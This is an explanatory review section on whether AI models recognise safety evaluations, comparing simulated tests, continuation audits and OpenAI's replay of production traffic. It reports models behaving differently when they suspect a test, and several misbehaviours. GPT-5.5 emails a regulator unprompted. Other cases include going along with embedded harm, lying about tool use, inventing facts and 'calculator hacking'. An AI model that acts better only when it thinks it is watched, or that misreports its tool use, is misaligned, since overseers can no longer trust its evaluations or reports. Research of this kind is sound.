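Researchers can find out which features reveal a test by changing the setting while keeping the task the same. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with records of real coding work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They summarised the tasks and reran them in a simulation, where another AI model played the user and made up the tools' output. When models saw a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most did no better than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time.

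When the same simulation instead gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research, they could easily tell it from ordinary coding work. This suggests that the important cue was the task rather than the setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but this result is less reassuring because the models could recognise the scenario.

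Making a test more realistic may also change it in other ways. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used 149 sets of instructions for simulated safety tests. In one version, an AI tester revised each of its messages several times to make it look more like real use. The table shows how often each model judged the test transcript more realistic than a real one (50% would mean it could not tell them apart) and how the average score for worrying behaviour changed.

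| Model | Ordinary version | Revised version | Worrying behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Besides being more realistic, the revised tests were longer, more gradual and less blunt, and they kept less closely to their instructions. The results therefore don't establish that three of the models had behaved better in the ordinary tests because they recognised them as tests. In the ordinary version, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it found documented wrongdoing and could reach no human. The revised version seldom created that situation. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm embedded in routine work. Brunswik's complaint about tied variables applies here, because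 realism changed together with the temptation to misbehave.

To make tests realistic, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real public coding sessions partway through and had an AI tester continue each one for up to three exchanges. The tester steered each session towards a situation such as a locked file that the model needed to edit. An AI judge compared some of the results with other real sessions and preferred them 42% of the time. It preferred the original sessions 43% of the time and tests built from scratch 29% of the time. Across 900 continued sessions, the three models under test voiced uncertain suspicions of being tested in five, and never stated outright that they were in a test.

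The realism comparison used only ten source sessions, and much of each transcript was real, which may have hidden flaws in the invented ending. The judge was not the model under test. One model, Kimi K3, produced text suggesting that the locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism", so the added situation could still act as a cue.

### Tests built from production traffic

Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI replay method described earlier, avoids invented situations by drawing user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. It succeeds a similar method OpenAI published in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

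The paper compares recognition by GPT-5.2 in real use, in replayed conversations and in six groups of conventional tests.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how others will check its work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

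Replay makes s almost equal to f in the earlier formula. Even if a model behaved 10 points worse whenever it took a case to be real, the error would be less than 0.03 points, based on the figures in the first row.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, but in a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the model that originally wrote a conversation still influenced the scores after a different model had rewritten the last nine messages. The problem may be small within one company's family of models and larger for an outsider who replays ChatGPT conversations on another company's model. In the forecast for GPT-5.4, which used an older model's conversations, the model said it was being tested about as rarely as in real use (2.7 and 2.2 per 100,000 replies), but that count would miss cases where it recognized a test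 without saying so.

The forecast rates of misbehaviour only roughly matched the rates in real use. The table shows cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for four of the 20 categories, chosen to show the range. OpenAI fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
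| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do sums while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption in eight. The 92% success rate in predicting trends (12 of 13), mentioned earlier, also refers to large changes. Across all 27 comparisons of prohibited content, the method predicted the direction correctly in 20.

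If GPT-5.4 had recognised the replays and behaved better in them, most forecasts should have been too low. Twelve were too low, seven were too high and one matched the outcome, which is compatible with chance. OpenAI traces its largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one. These errors remained when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

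### What a replay leaves out

Tools are the hardest part of a live setting to reproduce. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on the current state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When the second model had little information, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, picked the imitation as the real session in 11.6% of paired comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. If the two were indistinguishable, the expected rate would be 50%. A more capable judge might detect more differences.

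Replays have no consequences, and most of OpenAI's stop after one reply. In preliminary experiments on forecasting known faults, its researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. These experiments do not show how a model would behave over a long task in which its early actions changed what it could do later.

Random sampling also misses rare dangers. OpenAI searched about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. If the search found every kind that appeared at least ten times, it could rule out only kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000.

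A dangerous situation is also a valid cue that a model is being tested, because such situations are rare in real use. Suppose models encounter a certain opportunity for sabotage 100 times in real use, while testers stage it 10,000 times. A model in that situation could correctly be 99% confident that it was in a test, even if every name, file and message looked authentic. Ordinary conversations, by contrast, are mostly real use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and a model flagged every test and 5.38% of real conversations, only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be tests.

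For rare situations, testers can still measure how much a model's behaviour depends on the cues they can change. They could stage an opportunity for sabotage in two versions, one with realistic details and one with obviously artificial ones, and compare how often the model misbehaves. The task, the pressure and the available actions would stay the same. A difference would show that the details affect the model's behaviour. If there were no difference, the model might be acting without regard to whether it is in a test, or it might have inferred whether it is in a test from the situation itself, which is the same in both versions.
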